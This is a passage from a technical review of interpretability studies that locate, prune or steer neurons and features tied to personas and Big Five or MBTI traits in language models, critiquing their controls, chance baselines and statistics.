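Neither NPTI nor DPN-LE has a random control. This matters most for NPTI, because its damage closely follows the number of neurons it edits. If editing the same number of random neurons, matched for layer and typical activity, lowered GSM8K scores as much, the harm would come from the size of the intervention. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the damage that the neurons are multifunctional, but that conclusion is premature without this control. The trait scores are better evidence that the lists contain something relevant to personality, because a random edit is less likely to produce a convincing extravert.

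Both teams also scored only the trait they were trying to change. An edit that makes a model more extraverted might also make it more agreeable and less neurotic, especially if the lists overlap. Scoring all five traits after each edit would show whether the effects are selective, and it would require only more calls to the judge.

The largest gap for ablation is that nobody tested silencing by itself. NPTI always silences one pole's neurons while boosting the other's, and DPN-LE only adds and subtracts. A high extraversion score under NPTI could come entirely from boosting the extraversion neurons rather than silencing the introversion neurons.

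IRIS provides weak evidence for this. Wei and colleagues silence the opposite pole's neurons only for topics whose similarity weight exceeds 0.10. The weights for the 30 topics add up to 1, so they average 0.03. Under the published formula, a topic's weight could exceed 0.10 only if its cosine similarity to the question were about 1.2 higher than that of the other topics, on a scale from −1 to 1. That should be rare, so IRIS probably silences few neurons or none, yet its average trait score of 9.59 is higher than NPTI's. Wei and colleagues also found that silencing more neurons made the text less fluent.

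Testing whether a persona depends on its neurons would require a different experiment. A researcher would give the model an extravert prompt, silence only the neurons on the extraversion list, and see whether the answers became less extraverted. Silencing the same neurons under an agreeable or conscientious prompt would be cross-role masking. Deng and colleagues have already published the necessary lists.

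## Pruning a model down to one persona

Whereas the Big Five methods change only selected neurons, Ye et al. (ICLR 2026) delete much of the model. They collect text that fits a persona, find the weights the model uses most while processing it, and set the rest, often 60% of the total, to zero. The resulting pruning mask is meant to replace the role prompt, so that changing personas only requires changing masks.

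If the pruned model showed the persona, the surviving weights would be sufficient to produce it on their own. Steering an intact model cannot establish this. Ye et al. also make the stronger claim that different personas have their own subnetworks within one model, which would require the surviving weights to differ substantially from one persona to the next.

### Choosing which weights survive

Each weight connects one input of a layer to one of its outputs. The score multiplies the size of the weight by the average strength of its input on the persona's text, a sample of 128 sentences:

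score = |weight| × average |input activity|

The method then ranks the weights leading into each output and keeps the top share. Suppose that an output has four incoming weights and the method keeps half of them:

| Weight | Average input activity | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | kept |
| −0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | kept |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | deleted |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | deleted |

Pruning removes the largest weight because its input is close to zero, and keeps the weight of −0.2 because its input is strong. Pruning can still change the output a lot. If all four inputs are positive and at their average values, the output is 0.17 before pruning and −0.30 afterwards.

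The score comes from Wanda, a method for compressing a model with as little damage as possible. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. They measured input activity slightly differently and used 128 passages of general web text. Deleting half the weights lowered LLaMA-2 7B's average accuracy on seven tests from 59.7% to 56.2%, but hardly lowered the 70B version's.

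Ye et al. mainly change the text, using examples of a persona instead of web pages. Their score does not compare the persona with anything else, so a weight needed for every English sentence will rank highly for an introvert, an extravert and a doctor. They also test a version called "Sparse", which follows another compression method, SparseGPT, and accounts for how much each input varies.

### Contrastive pruning

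For opposite personas, such as wealth-seeking and wealth-rejecting, the team developed a contrastive version. It replaces the average activity with a standardised difference, much like the effect size that DPN-LE calculates for neurons:

score = |weight| × φ((average activity for persona 1 − average activity for persona 2) ÷ spread)

The spread combines the variation in both sets of text. φ can be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With invented activities for the opposite persona and a spread of 0.5, the same four weights give:

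| Weight | Activity, seeking | Activity, rejecting | Standardised difference | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | deleted |
| −0.2 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | deleted |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | kept |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | kept |

This is the reverse of the first result. The formula deletes the weights that matter most to both personas, presumably including many needed for grammar. Yet the pruned models wrote fluent paragraphs about company profits, and the published description does not explain how. A smoother φ, which the paper also allows, would protect some large weights but still not account for how much both personas use them.

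The procedure also prevents any weight in the mask for the "seeking" persona from being included in the mask for the "rejecting" persona. A small overlap between the masks of opposite personas therefore results from the procedure and is not evidence that the model stores the two personas separately.

### Personality types

The Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types. Each type has four letters: introverted or extraverted (I or E), intuitive or sensing (N or S), feeling or thinking (F or T), and perceiving or judging (P or J). Ye et al. acknowledge that it is not a validated psychological test and use it as a convenient measure of style. They pruned models with question-and-answer text for each type and then gave them an MBTI questionnaire. These are the published margins between the two letters of each pair:

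| Model | I minus E | N minus S | F minus T | P minus J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | −2 | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| INFP mask | +9 | +5 | +7 | +5 |
| ENFJ mask | −3 | +1 | +9 | −4 |
| ESFJ mask | −4 | −6 | +2 | −6 |
| INTP mask | +5 | +7 | −7 | +2 |
| INTJ mask | +3 | +3 | −7 | −12 |

Every margin has the right sign for its type, and 18 of the 20 moved in the intended direction. The two exceptions came from the ENFJ and INTJ masks, which made the model less intuitive than before. The masks therefore did not always strengthen the trait, contrary to what the team says.

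Across all 16 types, the Sparse version succeeded in 12 conversions (75%) with 60% of the weights deleted. Wanda succeeded in 11 (68.75%) with 40% deleted, but only 7 (43.75%) with 60% deleted. If success means matching all four letters, chance is 6.25%, the same score the unpruned model would get by always answering as an ENFJ. The type-specific text clearly has an effect, but the paper gives no MBTI results for prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning, so how pruning compares with those methods is unknown.

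A questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. When the team asked the pruned models for their personality type, the models named a type and listed its textbook features ("INFPs are known for being introspective, idealistic, and empathetic"). An introverted style in answers about travel or money, as in the Big Five experiments, would be better evidence of a persona.

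The masks also do not combine as cleanly as the team suggests. A mixture of 70% "introversion" and 30% "thinking" weights raised the introversion score from 5 to 8 and the thinking score from 8 to 10, but it also raised the sensing score from 5 to 7, which it was not meant to change.

### Power and wealth

For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the team used multiple-choice questions from a collection that Anthropic researchers generated with language models. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes the wealth questions as a choice between personal gain and an alternative, such as helping others or declining payment. The table shows how often each method led to the answer that fits the persona. The retrieval method puts relevant examples of the persona into the prompt, and fine-tuning trains the model on them:

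| Method | Power, Llama 2 13B | Wealth, Llama 2 13B | Power, Llama 3 8B | Wealth, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Retrieval | 45.5% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 59.0% |
| Wanda | 51.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Sparse | 52.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 65.5% |
| Wanda, contrastive | 54.0% | 66.0% | 58.5% | 69.5% |
| Sparse, contrastive | 56.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
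| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% |

Ye et al. say each question has two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The chance score may be lower for power-seeking, because *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that the original power-seeking questions have two to seven options. It also found that always choosing the first option would score 37.7% on those questions, compared with 48.3% on the wealth-seeking questions, which have two options.

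The role prompt therefore did worse than guessing on wealth, although it told the model to seek wealth. One likely reason is that the team used base models, which have no instruction tuning. The Llama 2 wealth scores in the main results match those that an appendix lists under "base model". The appendix also gives scores for pruned instruction-tuned models, with a best result of 70.5%, but it gives none for an instruction-tuned model with a role prompt, which is the comparison most users would care about.

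Some of the pruning results are also close to chance. All the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a test of 200 questions. With 200 questions, a model guessing between two answers would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. The best pruning result for power-seeking in Llama 2, 56.5%, falls within that range. The contrastive wealth scores are well above it, but fine-tuning did better in every column.

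The most important missing comparison is the intact model with no role prompt. Without its score, we can't tell how much of a result like 66% comes from pruning. Pruning by any method might also weaken a model's habit of giving balanced answers. The paper's example question is whether profit is a company's most important goal. The prompted model agrees but adds that profit "should not be the only goal". The model pruned with plain Wanda replies, without qualification, that profit should be the primary goal of any company. That answer could reflect a wealth-seeking persona, or the model could have lost some of its ability to qualify a statement.

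The third behaviour the team tested, identifying hallucinations, gave the highest scores. Contrastive pruning reached 96.0% in both models, compared with 58.5% and 63.5% for prompting. With two paired answers, chance is again 50%. But spotting a false statement is a skill, so this result is weak evidence about personas.

### Fictional characters

The characters come from RoleAgentBench, a test that Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *RoleAgent*, built from film, television and theatre scripts. Ye et al. used multiple-choice questions from five of them and did not test fine-tuning or contrastive pruning:

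| Script | Role prompt, both models | Retrieval, Llama 2 | Sparse, Llama 2 | Retrieval, Llama 3 | Sparse, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | 18.4% | 23.5% | 41.8% | 30.6% | 51.0% |
| *Harry Potter* | 42.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 47.6% | 54.0% |
| *Sherlock* | 42.1% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 60.5% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 29.5% | 34.1% | 50.0% | 34.1% | 61.8% |
| *The Merchant of Venice* | 41.7% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 70.8% |

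The role-prompt scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts. Two models might tie on one short test, but they are unlikely to tie on five. One model's scores may have been copied to the other by mistake, so at least one of the two comparisons with prompting is unreliable.

The pruned models also seem to have answered a different set of *Big Bang Theory* questions. The prompting and retrieval scores fit a test of 44 questions (29.55% is 13 out of 44). The pruned Llama 3's score of 61.76% does not match any whole number out of 44, but it does match 21 out of 34. If the questions were different, the 28-point gain is not a fair comparison.

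The chance level is uncertain as well. Liu and colleagues include true-or-false questions, for which chance is 50%, about a character's job, relationships, name and personality. They also include questions about how a character would react to different people. Ye et al. don't give the number of options in their version. With four options, chance would be 25%, which is higher than the prompted models' 18.4% on *Friends*. Scores of 50% to 55% would be clearly better than guessing among four options but not between two.

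The samples are also small. The *Merchant of Venice* scores are consistent with a test of 24 questions, so Llama 2's improvement from 41.7% to 54.2% would be only three more correct answers. The larger gains on *Friends*, where the scores are consistent with 98 questions, are harder to attribute to chance.

### How separate are the subnetworks?

The masks for opposite personality types are almost the same. On average, they differ by 1.34% for introvert and extravert (I/E), 1.08% for feeling and thinking (F/T), 0.76% for judging and perceiving (J/P), and 0.75% for intuition and sensing (N/S). If these are percentages of all the weights, and each mask keeps 400 of an output's 1,000 incoming weights, the introvert and extravert masks would differ at about 13 weights and have about 393 of their 400 kept weights in common.

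A small difference can still matter, since 1% of a 13-billion-parameter model is 130 million weights. But then the persona depends on a small adjustment to a large shared network, which is not what "subnetworks" suggests. The difference might also be partly noise. Ye et al. used a single random seed, so they can't say how much two masks for the same type would differ if they came from different samples of 128 sentences. If those masks also differed by about 1%, the masks would contain little specific to introverts.

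The models' internal activity points the same way. The team measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction:

| Pair | Layer 25 | Layer 39 |
|---|---|---|
| INFJ and INFP | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ISTJ and ESTJ | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Unpruned model and INFJ | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Unpruned model and INFP | 0.44 | 0.83 |

At layer 25, pruning changed the model's state greatly, but the results for INFJ and INFP were nearly the same. Most of the change must come from what the two masks have in common, probably just the removal of so many weights.

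In the first two pairs, switching failed and one type collapsed into its neighbour. Ye et al. attribute such failures to the small mask differences for N/S and J/P. That fits INFJ and INFP, which differ only in J/P, but not ISTJ and ESTJ, which differ only in I/E, the pair with the largest mask difference. The paper gives no similarity for a pair that switched successfully, so it is unclear whether 0.97 is unusually high.

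The team also tried deleting only 30% of the weights in the feed-forward blocks. This raised the N/S difference from 0.75% to 0.91% and the success rate from 43.75% to 56.25% (from seven types to nine). The higher success rate may be due to the greater separation, the lighter damage to the model, or both.

Power-seeking and wealth-seeking masks look much more distinct than the masks for opposite personality types. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one, was 0.40 with Wanda and 0.24 with Sparse, while opposite personality types would score about 0.97. It would be odd if two kinds of ambition were further apart than introversion and extraversion, so the gap may come from differences in subject matter. Questions about power and questions about money contain different words, while the text for the 16 personality types may cover similar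 topics.

Another appendix compares power-seeking directly with wealth-seeking, and its results are hard to interpret. Plain Wanda builds each persona's mask without using any other persona, so its score should not depend on the pairing. But on the wealth test it scored 64% when wealth-seeking was paired with wealth-rejecting and 56% when it was paired with power-seeking. If the second figure comes from applying the power-seeking mask to the wealth questions, it is a cross-role masking result, and the 8-point gap is some evidence of specificity. The paper doesn't make clear whether the team did this.

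### Restoring one layer at a time

For causal evidence, Ye et al. undid the pruning in one place at a time. Llama 3 8B answers the questionnaire as an ENFJ before pruning and as an INFP with the INFP mask. The team restored the deleted weights in a single matrix, left everything else pruned, and checked whether the answers moved back towards ENFJ:

| Restored weights | I / E | S / N | T / F | P / J |
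|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 17 | 15 / 4 |
| Layer 0, attention | 11 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 3 / 17 | 17 / 2 |
| Layer 3, feed-forward | 9 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 13 |
| Layer 25, feed-forward | 10 / 4 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 10 |

Restoring the layer 3 matrix had the largest effect. It changed the result from P to J and narrowed I's lead over E, as expected for a return to ENFJ. It also lowered N from 16 to 12 and F from 17 to 11, although INFP and ENFJ share those letters. The unpruned model may have milder preferences for N and F, or the restored weights may have disrupted the pruned model in general. The layer 25 result is more selective, because P fell by six points and no score outside the J/P pair changed by more than two.

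Ye et al. conclude that the restored weights were "causally necessary" for INFP, but these are the weights that the INFP mask had deleted. The test shows that the INFP answers depended on the absence of these weights. It doesn't show whether the persona needs the weights that the mask kept. A researcher could test this by giving the intact model an INFP prompt, deleting only the weights that the INFP mask keeps and the ENFJ mask deletes, and checking whether the answers change. Repeating the deletion under an ESTJ prompt would show whether the effect was specific to INFP.

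The team also infers that personas depend more on feed-forward blocks than on attention. But the matrices differ in size. In Llama 3 8B, the layer 3 feed-forward matrix has 14,336 × 4,096 weights, 3.5 times as many as the attention matrix in the table. It would be fairer to restore the same number of weights in each. Restoring an early matrix also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers were pruned for the input they received before the restoration.

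### A small loss from a low score

Pruning seems to do little harm to general ability. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.378 to 0.369 with Wanda and 0.362 with Sparse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it fell from 0.675 to 0.668 with Wanda and 0.653 with Sparse. Ye et al. report a largest loss of 1.6 points, but the HellaSwag loss with Sparse is 2.2 points.

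The MMLU result is less reassuring than it looks because the unpruned model scored only 0.378, where chance is 0.25. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B that Huang and colleagues studied got 63% of MMLU questions right as an expert, even with the option to abstain. The gap suggests that something in the test, perhaps the prompt or the way of reading answers, kept the score well below what the model could reach. The Sparse version lost an eighth of the unpruned model's 12.8-point margin over chance, and the loss might be much larger on a test where the model started at 65%.

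The paper attributes the small loss to the remaining weights being "untouched" and "fully dense", but this conflicts with its method, in which the masks delete a fixed share of every attention and feed-forward layer. It also doesn't state how much of the model the masks deleted for this test.

### Masks from neutral text

The paper and its appendices include no comparison with random masks or masks built from neutral text. Random masks would be a weak baseline because deleting 60% of the weights at random would probably leave the model unable to answer. Masks built from general web text, as in the original Wanda, would be much more informative. If they also raised the wealth-seeking score to 55% or 60%, the persona would explain little of the plain versions' results.

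*Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026) learns a mask over MLP neurons from about 20,000 questions and answers written in the voice of one persona, such as a 44-year-old financial analyst. The model gets the role prompt during both learning and testing, so the mask only has to preserve its ability to follow that prompt. GPT-4o-mini rates the role-play from 0 to 100. The unpruned Llama 3.2 3B scored 84.9. With a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, it scored 80.2 if the mask was learned from persona text and 32.5 if it was learned from ordinary instruction data. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model pruned with the instruction-data mask scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.71.

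The ordinary mask may not be a neutral comparison, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that a persona needs particular neurons. If the role prompt was on while the mask was trained on plain answers, the mask was in effect trained to ignore the role. LLM-Pruner, a general compression method, scored 70.6 on the same test, though it left more of the model in place. On a second role-playing test, it scored 48.4 and the persona masks scored 81.2. The advantage of persona text is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the comparison.

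Learning a mask can also add something to the model. The unpruned Qwen2.5 3B scored 45.5 on the second test, and the pruned version scored 80.9 without further training of its weights. Removing neurons that interfered with the persona could explain some of that gain. But choosing neurons to reproduce thousands of answers in the right voice is a form of training, so a successful mask doesn't prove that the persona already existed as a separate part of the network.

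To check whether their masks were stable, Kim and colleagues measured the mask overlap between every pair of ten personas, then repeated the process with a second random seed. The two sets of overlaps had a correlation of 0.99, so the same pairs of personas had similar masks each time. This does not show that the masks contained the same neurons each time, which would require comparing one persona's masks across seeds. Personas with similar descriptions also had more similar masks, with a correlation of 0.65, as expected if their training text was similar.

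For all ten personas, an individual mask gave better role-play than a single mask learned from all ten personas' text. This shows that specialising helps when the number of neurons is fixed, but the shared mask had to cover ten personas with as many neurons as each individual mask used for one. Cross-role masking, such as applying the financial analyst's mask while the model plays a law student, would test specialisation more directly.

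## Neurons for personality concepts: changing the representation without controlling the output

The experiments so far looked for the parts of a model that make it act in character. Harada and Hamada looked for neurons that represent the Big Five traits as concepts, and tested whether those neurons control what the model says about the traits. Their model reads a statement from a personality questionnaire and names the trait that the statement measures, rather than acting out the trait.

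The BFI-2 questionnaire has 60 short statements, 12 for each trait. The prompt describes the model as a classifier and lists the five trait names, and the model must answer with exactly one of them. The neuron experiments used Llama 3 8B.

### Ranking neurons by average precision

Harada and Hamada recorded each MLP neuron's response to every statement at the last token of the prompt, then sorted the statements from strongest response to weakest. A neuron is selective for extraversion if the extraversion statements rank near the top. Average precision measures this selectivity. To compute it, one goes down the list, notes at each extraversion statement what share of the statements so far are extraversion statements, and averages those shares.

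The order in this short example is invented. The statements come from a similar questionnaire that Frising and Balcells (2025) used in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*:

| Rank | Statement | Trait | Extraversion share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I start conversations. | Extraversion | 1/1 |
| 2 | I don't talk a lot. | Extraversion | 2/2 |
| 3 | I insult people. | Agreeableness | |
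| 4 | I am the life of the party. | Extraversion | 3/4 |
| 5 | I like order. | Conscientiousness | |
| 6 | I worry about things. | Neuroticism | |

The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or 0.92. With 12 extraversion statements among 60, a neuron that ranks all 12 first scores 1, and neurons that rank the statements at random score about 0.25 on average.

"I don't talk a lot" describes an introvert, but it counts as an extraversion statement because it measures that trait. The BFI-2 also mixes statements from both poles. A neuron with a high score therefore responds to the subject of sociability, whether the statement describes an outgoing person or a shy one, and there is no obvious reason why activating it should make a model outgoing. The NPTI method of Deng and colleagues, by contrast, compared extraverts with introverts, so its neurons could track which of the two the model was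 playing.

The last token of the prompt is also where the model computes its answer, so some of the selected neurons may respond to the upcoming word "Extraversion" rather than to the concept. Similarly, some of Huang and colleagues' expert units may respond to the upcoming letter "E".

### Where the neurons are and how little they overlap

The 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Agreeableness neurons were common in the earliest layers, while neuroticism and openness neurons mostly appeared later. Harada and Hamada suggest that agreeableness appears early because instruction tuning rewards cooperative answers, but this is a guess because they didn't test any base models.

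They then took the top 10% of neurons for each trait and measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.05. Every pair of traits overlapped far less than that, and extraversion overlapped the most with the others. The researchers conclude that the traits have largely separate neurons.

Part of this separation follows from the scoring. If a neuron ranks all 12 extraversion statements at the top, another trait's statements can fill ranks 13 to 24 at best, which gives that trait an average precision of at most 0.33. A high score for one trait limits the score for every other, so we should expect less overlap than between random sets. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method looks for neurons that separate one trait from the rest and would miss neurons that serve two traits together.

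### Reading a trait with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. This one had a weight vector w and a constant b for each trait, and gave each trait a score based on the residual stream h at the last token:

score for a trait = w · h + b

The probe predicts the trait with the highest score. For each layer, Harada and Hamada trained a probe on 59 of the 60 statements and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this so that each statement was tested once. Accuracy rose sharply in the early layers, reached a high level about a fifth of the way through the network, and stayed high to the end. The pattern was similar in seven models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

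In a two-dimensional plot, the five traits became more mixed in the later layers, although the probe could still tell them apart. A probe can therefore easily read information that forms no visible clusters. This matters for the medical experiment, where Liang and colleagues took overlapping clusters as a sign that the doctor roles were not distinct inside the model.

Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may rely on something correlated with the property, such as word frequency. A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information, and neither does a difference in a unit's activity. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

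### From the probe's reading to the model's answer

To turn an agreeableness statement into an "extraversion" one, Harada and Hamada clamped the extraversion neurons at their 99th percentile and the agreeableness neurons at their 1st. They calculated the high value from the 12 statements for the target trait and the low value from the 48 statements for other traits, so these are practically the highest and lowest values recorded. Clamping therefore holds thousands of neurons at their individual extremes at the same time, which a real statement is unlikely to do.

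The team clamped the top 30% of neurons for each trait in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. They used only statements that the probe had classified correctly. Boosting the target's neurons moved many readings to the target and few to any other trait. Suppressing the original trait's neurons moved about four readings to non-target traits for every one it moved to the target. Random movement among the wrong traits would have given a ratio of three to one, so suppression removed the original trait without directing the reading to a particular new one. Combining boosting and suppression worked best and moved the reading to the target in over 80% of trials for some traits.

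The model's own answers were much harder to change:

| Neurons clamped | What was measured | Moved to the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of layer 16 | Probe's reading | Over 80% for some traits |
| Layer 16 only | Model's answer | Close to 0% |
| Top 30% of the whole model | Model's answer | About 50% at best |

The usual summary of this experiment, 80% against 50%, understates the gap because the two interventions differ greatly in size. In Llama 3 8B, 30% of layer 16 is about 4,300 neurons per trait, while 30% of the whole model is about 138,000. The intervention hardly affected the answer when it was restricted to layer 16.

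The probe's success at layer 16 is partly to be expected. Clamping neurons adds a combination of their value vectors to the residual stream, and the probe takes a weighted sum of the result before any other layer can change it. The clamped neurons were also the ones that best separated the traits, and the probe had learned to detect that same difference. The model produces its answer only after about 15 more layers, which can use attention to retrieve information that earlier layers computed about the statement.

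Intervening on the whole model also reaches those later layers, but it is too broad to locate anything. Clamping the top 30% of neurons for one trait high and those for another low affects just over half of all MLP neurons if the two sets overlap as much as random sets would, and more if they overlap less. An earlier version by Harada and Hamada in Japanese, *大規模言語モデルにおける性格概念の表現位置と操作可能性* (2026), describes the same pattern of answers but gives the share as 10%, which would still be about 46,000 neurons per trait, more than NPTI edits on average.

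### Spillover into extraversion

Extraversion was the easiest answer to produce. When the target was agreeableness or neuroticism, about as many answers moved to a wrong trait as to the right one, and the wrong trait was often extraversion. Conscientiousness and openness were harder to produce. Harada and Hamada suggest that the interventions activated neurons that extraversion shares with other traits, since its set of neurons overlapped the most with theirs.

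Another possible explanation is that setting so many neurons to extreme values disrupts the model and makes it fall back on one label. If that label were "Extraversion", it would explain both the spillover and the high success rate for extraversion itself. Clamping an equal number of random neurons at their extremes would show which answer a damaged model tends to give, but the researchers report no such control, so we can't tell whether this happened.

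Even if two traits used separate neurons, changing one could still affect the other, because later layers can link them. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), steering one personality trait in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model consistently changed others, even after the steering vectors were made geometrically independent.

### Other cases where a probe misleads

Probes often rely on different features from the ones that affect a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model answered true-or-false questions with instructions to deceive. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the residual stream into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It ranked these features once by how heavily the probe weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's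 answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures, drawn from longer lists, changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones did. The features that shift a probe most can therefore be poor at controlling behaviour, though still better than random ones.

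*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a similar failure for one behavioural trait, risk calibration, which a probe could read accurately but steering could not control. It recommends reporting intervention results alongside probe scores.

The prompt also affects personality steering. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and found a direction in the residual stream for each trait. When the model had to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, steering with the extraversion direction could switch its choices from introverted to extraverted. Adding a description of an extraverted character to the prompt removed this effect completely. In free text, the researchers saw little change even without a description, though they judged this by reading the answers rather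 than scoring them. Steering that works with a neutral prompt may therefore have no effect when the prompt gives the model a role.

### Neuron lists for different topics

Harada and Hamada assume that each trait has one set of neurons, as do the NPTI and DPN-LE methods. Wei and colleagues used the lists that IRIS makes for each of its 30 topics to test whether a trait's neurons stay the same when the topic changes.

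The lists varied by topic. Across eight topics for conscientiousness, the researchers found that the share of neurons in a given layer differed by at most 2.23%, in layer 16. They also turned each list into a vector of firing rates, with zeros for unlisted neurons, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The greatest distance between two topics for the same trait was comparable to the distance between different traits. Similar topics were close together, so the variation is unlikely to be pure noise.

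That comparison exaggerates how much the topic affects personality neurons. It uses the greatest distance among the 435 pairs that thirty topics form, which is not typical. The vectors also contain raw firing rates, not differences between the two poles. For example, a neuron might fire on 70% of tokens for an extravert and 55% for an introvert when the subject is sport, but on 30% and 15% when it is money. Personality changes the neuron's firing rate by 15 points in both topics, but the raw rates would place the topics far apart.

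Neurons respond strongly to subject matter. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons in several layers across subjects. Nearly all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons at layer 5, but dissimilar subjects shared far fewer at layer 25.

Wei and colleagues also show that the activity for questions on four topics forms separate clusters. However, they used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to find the projection that best separates the topics. They do not report how many neurons two topics' lists have in common, which would be the most direct measure. Even this count could understate how similar the topics are. With a cutoff of 10 points, a neuron with a difference of 10.5 points for travel and 9.5 for money would be on only the travel list, although its response barely changed.

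### What topic-specific steering adds

IRIS weights each topic by its similarity to the new question, and a neuron's boost is the sum of the contributions from every topic whose list includes it:

boost = γ × a₉₅ × (sum over those topics of weight × f(δ))

The other symbols are the same as in NPTI. Both methods were tested on PersonalityBench and on SPBench, a new set with three questions per topic for each trait. These are the trait scores for Llama 3 8B, out of 10:

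| Trait | NPTI, PersonalityBench | IRIS, PersonalityBench | NPTI, SPBench | IRIS, SPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.63 | 9.04 | 9.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.09 | 8.51 | 8.66 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.90 | 9.58 | 9.63 |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.36 | 8.82 | 9.09 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.94 | 9.53 | 9.59 |
| Average | 9.43 | 9.59 | 9.09 | 9.26 |

IRIS's whole advantage over NPTI on PersonalityBench comes from openness. Without that trait, IRIS averages 9.57 and NPTI 9.67. The comparison for openness may also be unfair. Wei and colleagues say they used a strength of 1.4 for both methods, but their NPTI scores are identical to those of Deng and colleagues, who tried only strengths of 0.4 to 0.9 for openness.

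SPBench provides better evidence, since IRIS beat NPTI there on all five traits, with both methods at a stated strength of 1.1. IRIS also beat NPTI across a range of strengths. Five human judges ranked four methods on their PersonalityBench answers and gave IRIS an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.42 for a detailed personality prompt and 2.62 for NPTI. The improvement is probably real but small. A single list of neurons for all topics came within 0.17 points of IRIS on SPBench.

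It is less clear that the improvement comes from adapting to the topic. The softmax used to compute the topic weights leaves them nearly equal. If a question has a similarity of 0.5 to the travel vector and 0.2 to each of the other 29, travel gets a weight of 0.044 and every other topic gets 0.033. If f(δ) is the same throughout, a neuron found only on the travel list receives 4.4% of the full boost, while one found on every list except travel receives 95.6%. IRIS may work better mainly because it favours neurons that matter across many topics.

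Its topic matching is also weak. The researchers checked how often the two topics with the highest weights included the correct one, as judged by a separate text classifier. On PersonalityBench, they did for 6.1% of agreeableness questions, compared with 6.7% expected by chance. The best result was 27.2%, for openness on SPBench. Giving all 30 topics equal weights would show whether matching matters, but the published tests vary only the steering strength and the threshold for silencing neurons.

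### "The" neurons of a trait

Neither experiment supports calling a fixed set of neurons "the" extraversion neurons. Which neurons are listed depends on the texts the researchers compared, the token at which they measured activity and the cutoff they chose. Harada and Hamada found neurons that help identify statements about sociability, which may not be the ones that make a model sociable. Wei and colleagues found that the list also depends on the topic the model is discussing. But because steering with one list works almost as well as steering with 30, the lists probably share a core set of neurons, though its size is unknown.

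A model may also represent a trait as a pattern of activity across neurons that have other functions. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) describes this arrangement for abstract ideas in Qwen3.8-27B. Most neurons in the layer it examines contribute to several ideas, topics and languages, and only the whole set distinguishes an idea, such as a tipping point, from the topic in which it appears. If personality traits are represented the same way, a list of neurons leaves out how active each one is relative to the others, which is much of what identifies the trait.

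Such a pattern could be stable even if the lists are not. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched for one sparse-autoencoder feature per trait in an 8-billion-parameter model. Such a feature is a direction that can involve every residual dimension, not a set of neurons. To reduce the influence of topic, they compared opposite reactions to the same situation. They then kept only features that visibly changed the model's text when used for steering, because features with similar activity could have very different effects.

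They tested the chosen features on a separate set of everyday situations, in which the model had to recommend one of several courses of action. Steering up raised the share of extraverted choices from 44.6% to 66.1%, and steering down lowered it to 39.7%. The share of neurotic choices rose from 21.2% to 44.1% and fell to 10.2%. At least 94% of the answers remained valid. For openness, the share moved only from 52.1% to 54.4% and 51.6%. The results for extraversion and neuroticism are good evidence that a single direction can influence a trait across many situations, at least for some traits.

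## Removing a direction instead of single units

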